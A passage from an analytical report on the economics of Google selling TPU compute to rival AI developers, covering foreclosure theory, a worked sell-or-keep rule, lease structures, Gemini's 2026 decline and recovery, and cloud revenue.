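Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) included the remaining suppliers' behavior in their model and found that foreclosure can still result. When an integrated company stops selling an input, the other suppliers face less competition and can charge rivals more. Nvidia could therefore raise its prices if Google stopped selling TPUs. That would hurt Anthropic and also OpenAI, which may have used the threat of buying TPUs to bargain with Nvidia. Hart and Tirole object that models of this kind assume the integrated company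 can commit not to undercut the other supplier. Once Nvidia had raised its prices, Google would be tempted to sell TPUs for slightly less.

Google and Amazon both design chips and sell them to developers whose models compete with their own. Schutz (2010) studied a market like this, in which several integrated companies supply an input to rivals that don't make it. Even when the inputs were identical, competition didn't always push the input's price down to cost, and high prices were more likely when the final products competed fiercely.

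An owner can also hold a rival back without refusing to sell. Rey and Tirole describe how large American airlines once owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. Smaller airlines had to pay a high price to be listed, and their flights appeared in worse positions on the screen. A chip designer could do something similar by giving its own lab the newest chips first or by fixing the lab's software problems before its customers'. Outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from ordinary delays.

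*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) describes "overbuying", in which a company buys more of an input than it needs so that rivals have to pay more. Google would be doing this if it reserved more packaging capacity at TSMC than it needed in order to raise rivals' costs. But Google has been short of chips itself, so its large orders are easy to explain without this motive.

### When there aren't enough chips

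Most of these arguments assume that the supplier can make as many units as it wants. Hart and Tirole also studied a supplier with limited capacity, which fits AI chips in 2026 better. In that model, a supplier that merges with one of its customers sends its scarce output to that customer. The other customers lose a source of supply, and if one of them leaves the market, the remaining suppliers have fewer buyers and may stop investing. To prevent this, a second supplier may merge with the customer that was cut off.

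The model predicts that the integrated supplier sells to outsiders only when its partner is already at full capacity. Google sold TPUs while its own researchers were waiting for them, which appears to contradict the prediction.

One explanation is that Hart and Tirole assume a merger removes two companies' disagreements about prices and customers. Google Cloud and DeepMind have the same owner, but Cloud has to increase sales and DeepMind has to build the best model. Another explanation is that the next TPU may be worth less to DeepMind than to Anthropic. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, so each additional chip usually adds less than the one before. If the next TPU is worth less to DeepMind, selling it could be the right choice even though some researchers are waiting for chips.

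### A simple rule for one chip

The following rule combines these arguments for an owner with one unit of compute to sell or keep. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The owner should sell when

m > v + (1 − r) × (L − e × G)

- m is the owner's profit on the sale.
- v is what the unit is worth in the owner's own lab.
- r is the share of the unit that the rival would have replaced from another supplier.
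- L is what the owner loses for each unit of compute that the rival truly gains.
- e is the share of the rival that the owner holds.
- G is what the rival gains from a unit of compute.

The rival gains only 1 − r of the unit, because it would have got the rest anyway. The owner loses L in business as a result but gets back e × G through its shares in the rival.

Suppose m = 10, v = 6, L = 20, e = 0.15 and G = 30. The owner's stake returns 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, so each unit the rival gains on net costs the owner 20 − 4.5 = 15.5. If the rival could have replaced 90% of the chip, the right side is 6 + 0.1 × 15.5 = 7.55, which is below 10, so the owner should sell. If the rival could have replaced only half, the right side is 6 + 0.5 × 15.5 = 13.75, so the owner should keep the chip. The two choices are equal when r is about 74%.

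The table shows how the answer changes with the other numbers. The profit m stays at 10 and the rival's gain G at 30.

| Replaced elsewhere (r) | Worth in own lab (v) | Owner's loss (L) | Owner's stake (e) | Right side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 20 | 15% | 7.55 | Sell |
| 50% | 6 | 20 | 15% | 13.75 | Keep |
| 90% | 9 | 20 | 15% | 10.55 | Keep |
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 15% | 8.75 | Sell |
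| 50% | 6 | 20 | None | 16.00 | Keep |

Owning a stake in the rival makes selling only slightly more attractive. Google can hold at most about 15% of Anthropic unless the cap is waived, and at r = 50% a stake of that size lowers the right side by 2.25. The owner would need to hold 40% of the rival for selling to break even.

L depends on where the rival's new customers come from. When Anthropic gets more compute, Google loses little if Claude mostly wins business from OpenAI, and much more if Claude mostly wins it from Gemini.

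The hardest number to estimate is r. Anthropic found a lot of compute elsewhere in 2026, including about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, which suggests that r was high. But it paid far more for that compute. If Anthropic's budget had been fixed, it could have bought only 59% as many hours at an estimated $2.71 an hour for a GB300 as at $1.60 for an Ironwood chip. At r = 59%, the right side would be about 12.4, so Google should have kept the chip. Anthropic's budget wasn't fixed, though, because investors were willing to give it more money.

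A shortage also makes it harder for Google's rivals as a group to replace a chip that Google keeps. If every GPU is already sold, Anthropic can get another one only by outbidding someone else, who might be OpenAI or Meta. Google's rivals would then have one chip fewer between them, even though Anthropic had replaced the one Google kept. Google should therefore count all its rivals when it estimates r, which lowers r and strengthens the case for keeping the chip.

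Over a few years, the supply of chips can change. TSMC could use wafers Google didn't order to make more GPUs for Nvidia, and Anthropic could buy those. If Google ordered a chip only because Anthropic wanted it, the chip would never have been available to DeepMind, so its v is zero.

### What the rule leaves out

Selling or renting chips to rivals can help pay for new ones. Renting an Ironwood chip to Anthropic would earn Google an estimated profit of $0.32 an hour, or about $14,000 over five years. That would cover a little over half the price of another chip, based on the roughly $25,000 Anthropic was expected to pay Broadcom for each one it bought outright. The income helps only if Google is short of money, and in 2026 chips and power limited it more than money did.

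A demanding customer also makes the chip better, as Anthropic did for Trainium. DeepMind benefits, without paying, from some of the improvements that TPU customers prompt. The benefit is probably largest from the first big customer and smaller from the tenth.

The rule compares the two choices at a single moment, but Google signs contracts that last for years. In the table, the rule's numbers are amounts per year, r is 90%, and there is an even chance that a chip's value to the owner's lab rises from 6 to 14 after two years. The table shows the owner's total gain from selling a chip instead of keeping it.

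| | Worth stays at 6 | Worth rises to 14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract | +12.25 | −11.75 | +0.25 |
| Contract the owner can end after two years | +12.25 | +4.90 | +8.58 |

The five-year sale looks clearly profitable when the owner signs it, because 10 is more than 7.55, but on average it earns almost nothing. The right to take the chip back is worth more than 8.

Finally, compute may be worth more early in a race. Better models can help researchers build the next ones (recursive self-improvement), so a lab that gets ahead may extend its lead. Suppose this makes v, L and G all grow by 20% a year for three years, while the profit on the sale stays at 10. At r = 90%, the right side would rise from 7.55 to about 13, which is more than the profit on the sale, so the owner should have kept the chip. An increase of about a third would be enough to change the decision. If rivals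 can quickly copy each other's advances, the lead doesn't last and the effect is much smaller.

### Google Cloud's case for selling

Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian has defended the sales several times. When an analyst asked him in April 2026 whether Anthropic was a partner or an enemy, he replied, "As a platform company, you choose where you compete and where you collaborate." According to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud CEO Kurian on AI model evolution* (2026), he added that Google needs enough revenue, from as many sources as possible, to keep investing in models.

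He gave more detailed reasons in an interview that month, Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. The interviewer asked whether it was still a win for Google if Anthropic won deals at Gemini's expense. Kurian said that Google earns money from many parts of its technology, that TPU revenue helps to fund its research, and that "we don't see it as a zero sum". He also made two practical points:

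- People use chatbots and search less at night, so some TPUs would sit idle if Google kept them all. With outside customers, Google can rent out that spare time.
- A larger volume of chips gets Google better terms from its suppliers, which lowers the cost of every TPU.

Idle capacity at night is a real but limited reason to sell chips. If demand for Gemini halved for eight hours a day, a sixth of the daily capacity that serves it would be free. Google could use that capacity for short rentals, which don't require a five-year contract, or for DeepMind experiments that can pause in the morning.

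Better supplier terms make DeepMind's own chips cheaper but don't necessarily bring it more of them. In the same interview, Kurian said that TPUs for other companies' data centres come out of the same global allocation as the rest. So in the short run, chips that go to customers aren't available to DeepMind.

Kurian called that way of looking at the shortage "an overly simplistic view". He pointed out that Google doesn't have to spend its own capital on TPUs that customers pay for in their own buildings. He also sees buyers who don't compete with Gemini, such as the trading firm Citadel Securities and the US national laboratories. L is close to zero for these customers, so selling to them is much easier to justify than selling to Anthropic.

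Pichai has described the policy more cautiously. In July 2026 he said that Google would increase TPU sales in line with demand, its supply constraints and what it needs for frontier models (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). That is close to the rule, with DeepMind's needs as v, but it only works for chips that Google hasn't already promised to someone else.

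Google also has to convince customers that it won't cut them off. Rey and Tirole use the example of the American telephone company AT&T, which decided in 1995 to separate from its equipment-making business. The regional telephone companies were major buyers of AT&T's equipment and were about to become its competitors. They had reason to fear that the equipment business would favour AT&T, and might have bought from someone else. Rey and Tirole show that an owner in this position can earn more by selling off its supply business than by keeping it.

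TSMC avoids competing with its customers by not designing chips of its own, as Lightsource, a company that sells purchasing software, notes on its blog. Amazon does compete with some of its customers, as Google does, but it has served Netflix since 2010 while running a rival video service. Google hasn't separated its TPU business from its AI lab, so a long contract is one of the few ways it can reassure a customer like Anthropic.

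### SemiAnalysis's case against the contracts

Kan and colleagues think Google gave up the resource DeepMind needed most. They call compute "the lifeblood of AI progress" and say Google sold enormous amounts of it to Gemini's fiercest competitors "without any hope of ever returning it to DeepMind". They think Google's leaders treated TPUs as an ordinary product because they didn't believe strongly enough that AI would become extremely powerful. As evidence, they cite Kurian's description of TPUs as "general purpose infrastructure".

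They also explain why Google Cloud would win the argument inside the company. They estimate that Gemini was earning revenue at a rate of $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, and that Google Cloud's sales of AI computing and TPUs to outsiders would reach roughly $200 billion by the end of 2027. A manager comparing those two numbers, neither of which includes the harm to DeepMind's research, would find it hard to turn down a large customer.

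Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast in March that "Google screwed up". According to Lightsource's summary of his account, Anthropic secured its TPUs before Google realised how much compute Gemini would soon need. He said the size of the deal shocked people at DeepMind, and Google went back to TSMC to ask for more capacity.

Lightsource offers a less personal explanation. It argues that both divisions made reasonable decisions for themselves, but nobody was responsible for compute across the whole company. Google Cloud gained a famous customer and proof that TPUs could compete with Nvidia's chips, while DeepMind wanted the same chips for experiments. Lightsource's product is meant to solve this kind of problem, so it has a reason to see one here. Kurian says that he, Pichai and other leaders meet regularly to divide the compute. His team builds the infrastructure for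 all of Alphabet and runs the business that sells it, which gives him a large say on both sides.

Google's deal with SpaceX is some of the best evidence for SemiAnalysis's view. Google agreed to pay about $11.50 an hour for each GPU, while Anthropic was paying Google an estimated $1.60 an hour for each Ironwood chip, which has nearly the same peak speed. If an hour of compute was worth $11.50 to Google, it was giving up far more on each TPU than the $0.32 it earned, so by the rule it should have kept those chips.

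That comparison overstates the mistake. Google needed those GPUs urgently for one part of its business and wouldn't have paid that price for a million of them. It also agreed to the Anthropic deal in October 2025, when it may not have expected such a severe shortage. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the contract was too long than that Google was wrong to sell.

Kan and colleagues themselves describe Google as slow, bureaucratic and unable to keep its best researchers. If those are DeepMind's main problems, more TPUs would have helped it less than their argument suggests. But the shortage of compute and the loss of researchers are connected, since some researchers said they left because they couldn't get enough compute.

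### Leases that the owner can end

SpaceX chose the opposite kind of contract. Its agreement with Anthropic nominally runs until May 2029, but Musk described it as a 180-day lease because either company can leave on 90 days' notice after that. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX's Data Center* quotes him as saying that SpaceX asked for the short term and that "we might need it back at some point".

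SpaceX gave up little by leasing out its older site. Musk's AI lab had already moved its training to a newer one, Colossus 2, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The older site had more than 220,000 GPUs of several generations, and Tom's Hardware reports that this mixture made it inefficient for training. It was good enough for inference, where the chips don't have to work in step. In the rule's terms, the site had a low v for SpaceX and a high m, so leasing it out was an easy decision. Google, by contrast, committed its newest TPUs, which DeepMind wanted.

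SpaceX also got a high price. Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) estimate in *Meta Compute* that it earns three times as much per megawatt from Anthropic as other cloud companies charge, and four times as much from Google. Both customers paid this much for chips they could lose in three months because they can leave too, and because they were short of compute that was ready to use.

Few companies can offer such terms. Smaller cloud companies borrow to buy their GPUs, and lenders want to see a customer signed up for several years. Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis said in July that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have afforded to offer them but had more valuable long-term uses for their compute. For Google, they named the growth of TPUs and of its cloud AI platform. SemiAnalysis was therefore saying that long TPU deals were worth more to Google's cloud business than short leases.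 A month later, it argued that those long deals had ruined DeepMind's chances.

Meta wants to follow SpaceX. In July 2026 it was in early talks to lease compute to Anthropic for two years for more than $10 billion, paid monthly, according to The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) notes that this could make Meta a competitor of the big cloud companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was comparing m and v when he told Bloomberg that offers were so high that renting out compute could sometimes make more sense than using it, according to the newsletter ARPU.

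One argument for short leases is that training comes in bursts. The trade publication Capacity says a training run can use nearly all of a cluster for weeks, after which use may fall to 30–50% until the next run. If the busy and quiet periods are equally long and use in the quiet ones averages 40%, about 30% of the capacity is free on average. But a lease with 90 days' notice doesn't fit into a gap of a few weeks, and some analysts say Meta has no spare capacity anyway. The stronger reason for Meta to insist on a 90-day notice period is that it doesn't know how much compute its lab will need next year.

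Short leases have drawbacks for the customer, especially when the owner is also a rival. In posts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Musk said that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make sure AI was good for humanity. He also said that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute, so a customer depends on a competitor's opinion of its conduct.

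Google would also find it harder than SpaceX to sell on these terms, because SpaceX leases Nvidia GPUs that already run most developers' software, while moving to TPUs takes work. By the earlier estimate, a company that spent $50 million on the switch would need about 11,000 chips to earn the money back in a year, and roughly 45,000 to earn it back in 90 days, before Google could reclaim the chips.

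Google could have chosen something in between, such as letting part of each contract expire every year, or offering Anthropic a lower price in return for the right to take back some chips with a year's notice. The example with the five-year contract suggests that the right to take chips back would have been worth paying for. Anthropic would probably have asked for a large discount, since it has to plan its training runs a year or more ahead.

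## What happened to Google's position after it began selling to rivals?

Google's models led the field in November 2025, a month after the company agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. By August 2026 they had dropped to eighth or ninth place, and in late October they were briefly first again. Meanwhile, Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, and Google's stake in Anthropic grew to about $147 billion. Google kept selling TPUs through both the decline and the recovery, so the sales alone can't explain either.

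### From first place to eighth

Gemini 3 Pro was the leading model in November 2025. Kan and colleagues, who later became Google's best-known critics, call it arguably the best in the world then and say it led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to declare a "code red". Google was due to deliver the gigawatt of TPUs it had promised Anthropic in 2026, so that deal can't have taken compute away from Gemini 3.

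Over the next few months Google mostly released Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line. In May 2026 Pichai said the next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would come out in June, but it did not, according to ifanr's *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (2026). Kan and colleagues reported industry talk that the model was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. They say Google then quietly cancelled the model.

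Outside developers' use of Gemini was still growing, but more slowly. SemiAnalysis estimated that traffic through Google's own programming interface rose 60% in the first quarter of 2026, to 16 billion tokens a minute, and 38% in the second, to 22 billion.

Senior people were also leaving. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Kan and colleagues say that most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning specialists had left too.

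Google announced a reorganisation on 5 August, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini and now reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU programme, left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three other senior engineers, including Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's leaders. Alphabet invested in the company and will supply its computing. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% that day.

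Two days later, Kan and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that Google would keep releasing models, but that its odds of matching the best in the field again had "dropped to zero". They blamed the departures, a poor division of compute and a slow, bureaucratic culture. They considered whether new leaders could start afresh, perhaps by buying a smaller lab, but put the chance of that working at basically zero too. In a July note to clients, they had said that both Meta and SpaceXAI would likely overtake Google by the end of the year.

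### Four models in seven weeks

Google released the first Gemini 4 model eight weeks after the reorganisation and three more by mid-November. The table gives their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Position on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 (older version of the index) | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
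| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | First |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Not compared here | A faster Flash model |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Argon was Google's first large model in more than seven months. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it scored 23 points higher on the firm's index than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and put Google back among the top three labs. Artificial Analysis changed the index on 27 October, the day before Carbon came out, so Argon's original score of 53 isn't comparable with Carbon's 59. On the new version, Argon scores 50.

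Carbon's lead was narrow. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model came first in four of the nine tests but was behind in coding and office work. It scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, three points below Claude Opus 5.5. Google also limited Carbon to selected users at first.

Google's lead lasted less than three weeks. By 17 November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed Carbon. Neon came out the next day and ranked third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But Neon cost $6.86 for an average coding task, compared with $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored about the same on those tasks. Google entered December as one of the three leading developers, but its best model trailed one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

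The four releases are better counted as one success than as four. TMTPost's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* notes that, according to Google's own documents, Carbon was developed from Argon, and Hydrogen and Neon were adapted from Carbon. Neon's score of 61 also came from its highest effort setting. At the same setting, Neon and Carbon scored the same.

### SemiAnalysis takes it back

Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the August article, apologised to Google in his own name after Carbon's results came out. On 20 November, SemiAnalysis followed with a joke "apology form" on X, addressed to Hassabis, with ticked reasons that included not reading the model's documentation and believing a room-mate who worked at Anthropic. ifanr reports that the firm withdrew the first "is" from its headline, "Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking", which changes the slang from "Gemini is finished" to praise for what Gemini had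 done.

Hassabis accepted the apology. Arthur Douillard, a researcher at DeepMind, said his team had printed the August article and kept it on their desks as a reminder. He agreed that some of the problems it described had been real.

The forecast gave Google no chance of returning to the top, but Google did so 82 days later. The July prediction about Meta and SpaceXAI was also doing badly by mid-November, when Neon was ahead of both companies' models overall. However, Carbon had scored below a model from each of them on one test of office work.

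SemiAnalysis didn't retract its argument that Google had sold compute DeepMind needed. It had also correctly predicted that Google Cloud's growth would speed up. Growth rose from 82% in the second quarter to 103% in the third.

### Why Google fell behind

The sales to Anthropic were large enough to matter. The gigawatt of chips due in 2026 is about 600,000 Ironwoods, or 1.4 million H100 equivalents, nearly as much compute as Epoch AI estimates DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. If DeepMind had received half of those chips, it would have had about 44% more compute than it started the year with.

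The timing fits less well. Sales of TPU systems were small in the second quarter, when Google was falling behind, and had grown by the third, when it was finishing Argon. If sales had been the main cause, Google should have kept slipping as deliveries rose. This is only weak evidence, because Google's total chip supply was also growing, and DeepMind may have had more chips each quarter despite the sales.

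Google's poor division of compute among its own projects explains more of the detail than its sales to rivals do. ifanr reports that a shortage of compute, together with disagreements between project leaders, left coding with few resources. Kavukcuoglu later said the team had been concentrating on Flash models, which it could improve quickly. Such choices can affect a project more than a sale does. If a lab has 100 units of compute and uses five for coding, ten more units divided in the same way would add only half a unit to coding, while moving ten units from another project would triple the amount used for coding.

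Test results support this. On Terminal-Bench 4, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, Argon scored 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 4%. Over the same period, Google's models became five points less accurate at recalling facts. So the biggest gains came in work that Artificial Analysis describes as historically weak for Gemini, as one would expect if Google had neglected that work and then changed its priorities.

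These two explanations overlap. A lab with plenty of chips doesn't have to choose between Flash models and coding, and every TPU Google sold made the choice harder. The sales could have hurt Google by worsening the shortage that forced DeepMind to choose, even if a better choice would have avoided most of the harm.

The departures are harder to judge. Dean, Vinyals and their colleagues left in August, after Google had fallen behind, so their leaving can't have caused that. Shazeer and the reinforcement learning specialists left earlier, and reinforcement learning is important for coding. Google's troubles probably caused some of the departures, since former researchers have given the lack of compute as a reason for leaving.

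Google also fell in the rankings partly because its newest large model was from early in the year, while its rivals had released newer ones. Rankings compare models that people can test, so a lab that skips one release can lose several places even if its unreleased work is going well.

### Why it recovered

Gemini 4 was under way before the reorganisation. On 22 July, two weeks before the reorganisation was announced, Pichai told investors that Google had begun its most ambitious pre-training run so far. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He also said Google had concentrated a lot of compute on Gemini 4 and hoped to release new versions almost monthly.

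Kavukcuoglu has since said that DeepMind develops several generations of models at once, with one group finishing the current model while two others work on the next two. ifanr concludes that Gemini 4 took at least a year to develop. Much of that work took place under Hassabis and Dean, and some of it probably involved people who had left by the time the model came out. If so, the effects of losing them may not appear until later generations.

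Eight weeks is long enough to affect post-training, and the new structure may have settled some of the disputes that had left coding short of compute. Google Cloud's managers also hoped Kavukcuoglu would ease the dispute over TPUs, according to foreign press reports cited by ifanr. But he was already DeepMind's chief technology officer, so the change of direction was smaller than the headlines suggested.

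Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). DeepMind didn't separate the effects of the two, and a company explaining its own success has little reason to dwell on earlier mistakes.

If extra compute did lift Argon above the trend, that partly supports Google's critics, because it suggests that more compute would have helped Gemini in the spring too. SemiAnalysis could therefore have been right that compute was holding DeepMind back but wrong to think that Google wouldn't find more.

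### What Google Cloud earned

Google Cloud had its best year ever while Gemini was struggling. The figures below come from Haranas, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and, for the second quarter, a blogger's table of Alphabet's results in Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026).

| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
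|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.2 billion | $24.8 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | – | 82% | 103% |
| Operating income | $3.6 billion | $8.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Operating income as a share of revenue | 24% | 36% | 36% |

Google Cloud accounted for about 62% of Alphabet's revenue growth in the third quarter. Cloud's operating income rose by $7.5 billion, equal to about 80% of the increase for the whole company. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, so Alphabet was relying on Cloud more than before.

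Only part of this growth came from selling TPU systems for other companies' buildings. Parekh notes that Alphabet gave no figure for those sales, but Kan and colleagues estimate that the rest of Google Cloud grew by a little over 70% in the second quarter. If the rest had grown by 73% again in the third quarter, it would have brought in about $26.2 billion, leaving $4.5 billion for TPU systems. If it had grown by 90%, TPU systems would have brought in only $1.9 billion.

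That range is 6–15% of Cloud's revenue. Kan and colleagues think TPU systems earn an operating margin in the low 30s percent, so the systems would have supplied roughly $0.6–1.4 billion of the $11.1 billion profit. Kurian told investors that Cloud's growth was very strong even without them.

The estimate leaves out TPUs that customers rent in Google's own data centres, which are part of its ordinary cloud business. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages about $4 billion a quarter. If Anthropic were already spending at that rate, it would account for 13% of Google Cloud's revenue, but spending under contracts like this usually starts lower and grows.

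Rijo reports that at the end of September Alphabet had $567.7 billion of signed business that it had not yet delivered, including $16.8 billion from Crux AI. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google Cloud would be at most about a fifth of the total. Investors weren't entirely pleased with how much Alphabet was spending on the chips and buildings to serve these customers, and its shares fell nearly 12% the day after it published the results.

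### What the Anthropic stake is worth

Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, Google's 1.77 billion shares were worth about $147 billion. Google had paid about $33 billion for them, including $10 billion for shares bought at the offer price, leaving it with a paper gain of about $114 billion.

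Google's stake was worth less than $201 billion, which is 13.4% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. That valuation probably counts shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those promised to employees and lenders. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, puts the company's value at $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading. If the share price rose in proportion, Google's stake reached about $157 billion.

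In June, before the shares were on sale, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) valued Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion, based on 14% of a $965 billion valuation. That method probably overstates the stake's value for the same reason, so the true increase since June may be larger than these figures suggest.

These gains can also reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on all its shareholdings in the third quarter, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier, and its net income fell 24% even though its operating income rose 30%. Selling a stake as large as its one in Anthropic would take time and could push the price down.

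Google's stake in Anthropic isn't simply a reward for selling TPUs, since Google had invested long before the October 2025 agreement and Anthropic also had chips from Amazon and Nvidia. How much of the stake's value is a return on supplying TPUs depends on how much less Anthropic would be worth without them. If it would be worth a tenth less, the return is about $15 billion, more than the estimated $8.4 billion Google would make from renting Anthropic 600,000 Ironwood chips for five years at a profit of $0.32 per chip per hour. If Anthropic could have replaced every TPU at little extra cost, the return is close to zero.

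### What one company's history can show

Google's recovery disproves the strongest claim against selling, that a developer can't return to the top after selling large amounts of compute to its rivals. It doesn't show that the sales were harmless, since Google might have released Gemini 3.5 Pro on time and never lost its lead if it had kept the chips. But without Anthropic's promise to pay for them, Google might have ordered fewer chips, leaving DeepMind with no more compute than it had.

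The full effect of these sales is also not yet known. Most of the TPUs that Anthropic is expected to buy directly by the end of 2027 had not shipped when Gemini 4 came out. An experiment that DeepMind couldn't run in late 2026 would affect a model released in 2027 or later.

Comparing developers that sell compute with developers that keep it would help, but there are far too few for a statistical test. If selling lowered a developer's chance of having the best model in a given year from 40% to 30%, a serious loss, detecting the difference by the usual standards would take about 350 yearly results from each group. The world has about five frontier developers, and large sales of compute to rivals began only recently.

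Google's internal records would be more useful evidence. They should show how many chips DeepMind had each quarter, which experiments its researchers asked to run, and which they had to postpone. If other labs later succeeded with ideas that DeepMind had postponed, that would be good evidence that the shortage hurt its research.

Unplanned changes in chip supply could help show whether the sales caused the shortage. If a customer's data centre opened late and DeepMind used the chips for a few months, researchers could compare the lab's results in those months with its results before and after. Google wouldn't have chosen the delay, so researchers could separate the effect of the extra chips from the effect of a new strategy.

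## Does the choice of chip explain which models succeed?

The choice of chip explains little about which AI models lead. In late 2026 the three best models came from Google, which trains on its own TPUs; OpenAI, which trains mainly on rented Nvidia GPUs; and Anthropic, which uses several kinds of chip owned by other companies. The amount of compute and the quality of the training methods match the results better, though five companies are too few to separate the causes. A chip with immature software can still delay a developer by months, as DeepSeek reportedly found when it tried to train on Huawei's chips.

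### The leading models and their chips

The table covers the five largest American developers and their best public models in late November 2026. The scores are from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The firm's *OpenAI* page gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 62. The chip column relies partly on statements about earlier models (GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and Gemini 3 for Google) and, for Anthropic, about the Claude family as a whole.

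| Developer | Best public model | Score | Chips used for training | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Above 61 | TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs | Cloud and leasing companies |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | Nvidia GPUs | Cloud companies |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | TPUs | Google |
| Meta | – | Below 61 | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | – | Below 61 | Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX |

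Two of the three leaders own very little of the hardware they use, while Meta and SpaceX, which own most of theirs, were behind. Google is the only company in the table that leads, owns its chips and designs them.

OpenAI also shows that a developer can fit a model to a chip it didn't design. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the model for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, trained it on them and runs it on them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, analyzed weeks of customer traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among a GPU's cores, which made text generation more than 20% faster.

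Rankings over a longer period look better for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reports that eight models set a new record on it between August 2025 and early June 2026: six from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. But Nvidia's chips may not explain OpenAI's records, because OpenAI probably also had the most compute, and it released a stronger model every month or two, which gave it more chances to set a record.

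### Five companies and too many differences

The closest comparison is between Google and OpenAI, which had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025 but used different chips. A year later, their best models scored 61 and 62. This suggests that the chip made little difference, but the two companies also have different researchers, data and methods, and a better chip at one of them could have made up for weaknesses in those areas.

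Google trained its models on TPUs throughout Gemini's fall and recovery in 2026. Newer generations of TPU arrived in that time, but the kind of chip stayed the same, so it can't explain the fall or the recovery.

The amount of compute fits the table better than the choice of chip does. The three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 had the three best models a year later. If the models' ranking were unrelated to compute, that result would occur one time in ten. This suggests that compute matters, but the compute estimates for Anthropic and Meta overlap, and successful models also bring in money to buy compute.

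Public rankings also depend on what companies choose to release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at their public ones. A developer with a better chip might therefore have a lead that outsiders can't see.

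### Did Gemini 3 prove that TPUs are better?

Patel and colleagues made the best-known argument for the TPU in November 2025. They called Gemini 3, which Google had trained entirely on TPUs, "concrete proof" of what the chips could do. By contrast, they said OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a widely used frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. They considered pre-training the hardest job for AI hardware, so they saw OpenAI's difficulty as a sign of how much Google's TPUs had achieved.

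A year later OpenAI published data that help to check this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gave the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a lower loss means better prediction. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the example "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after "I really like", and the model's loss is the average of these numbers over a large text.

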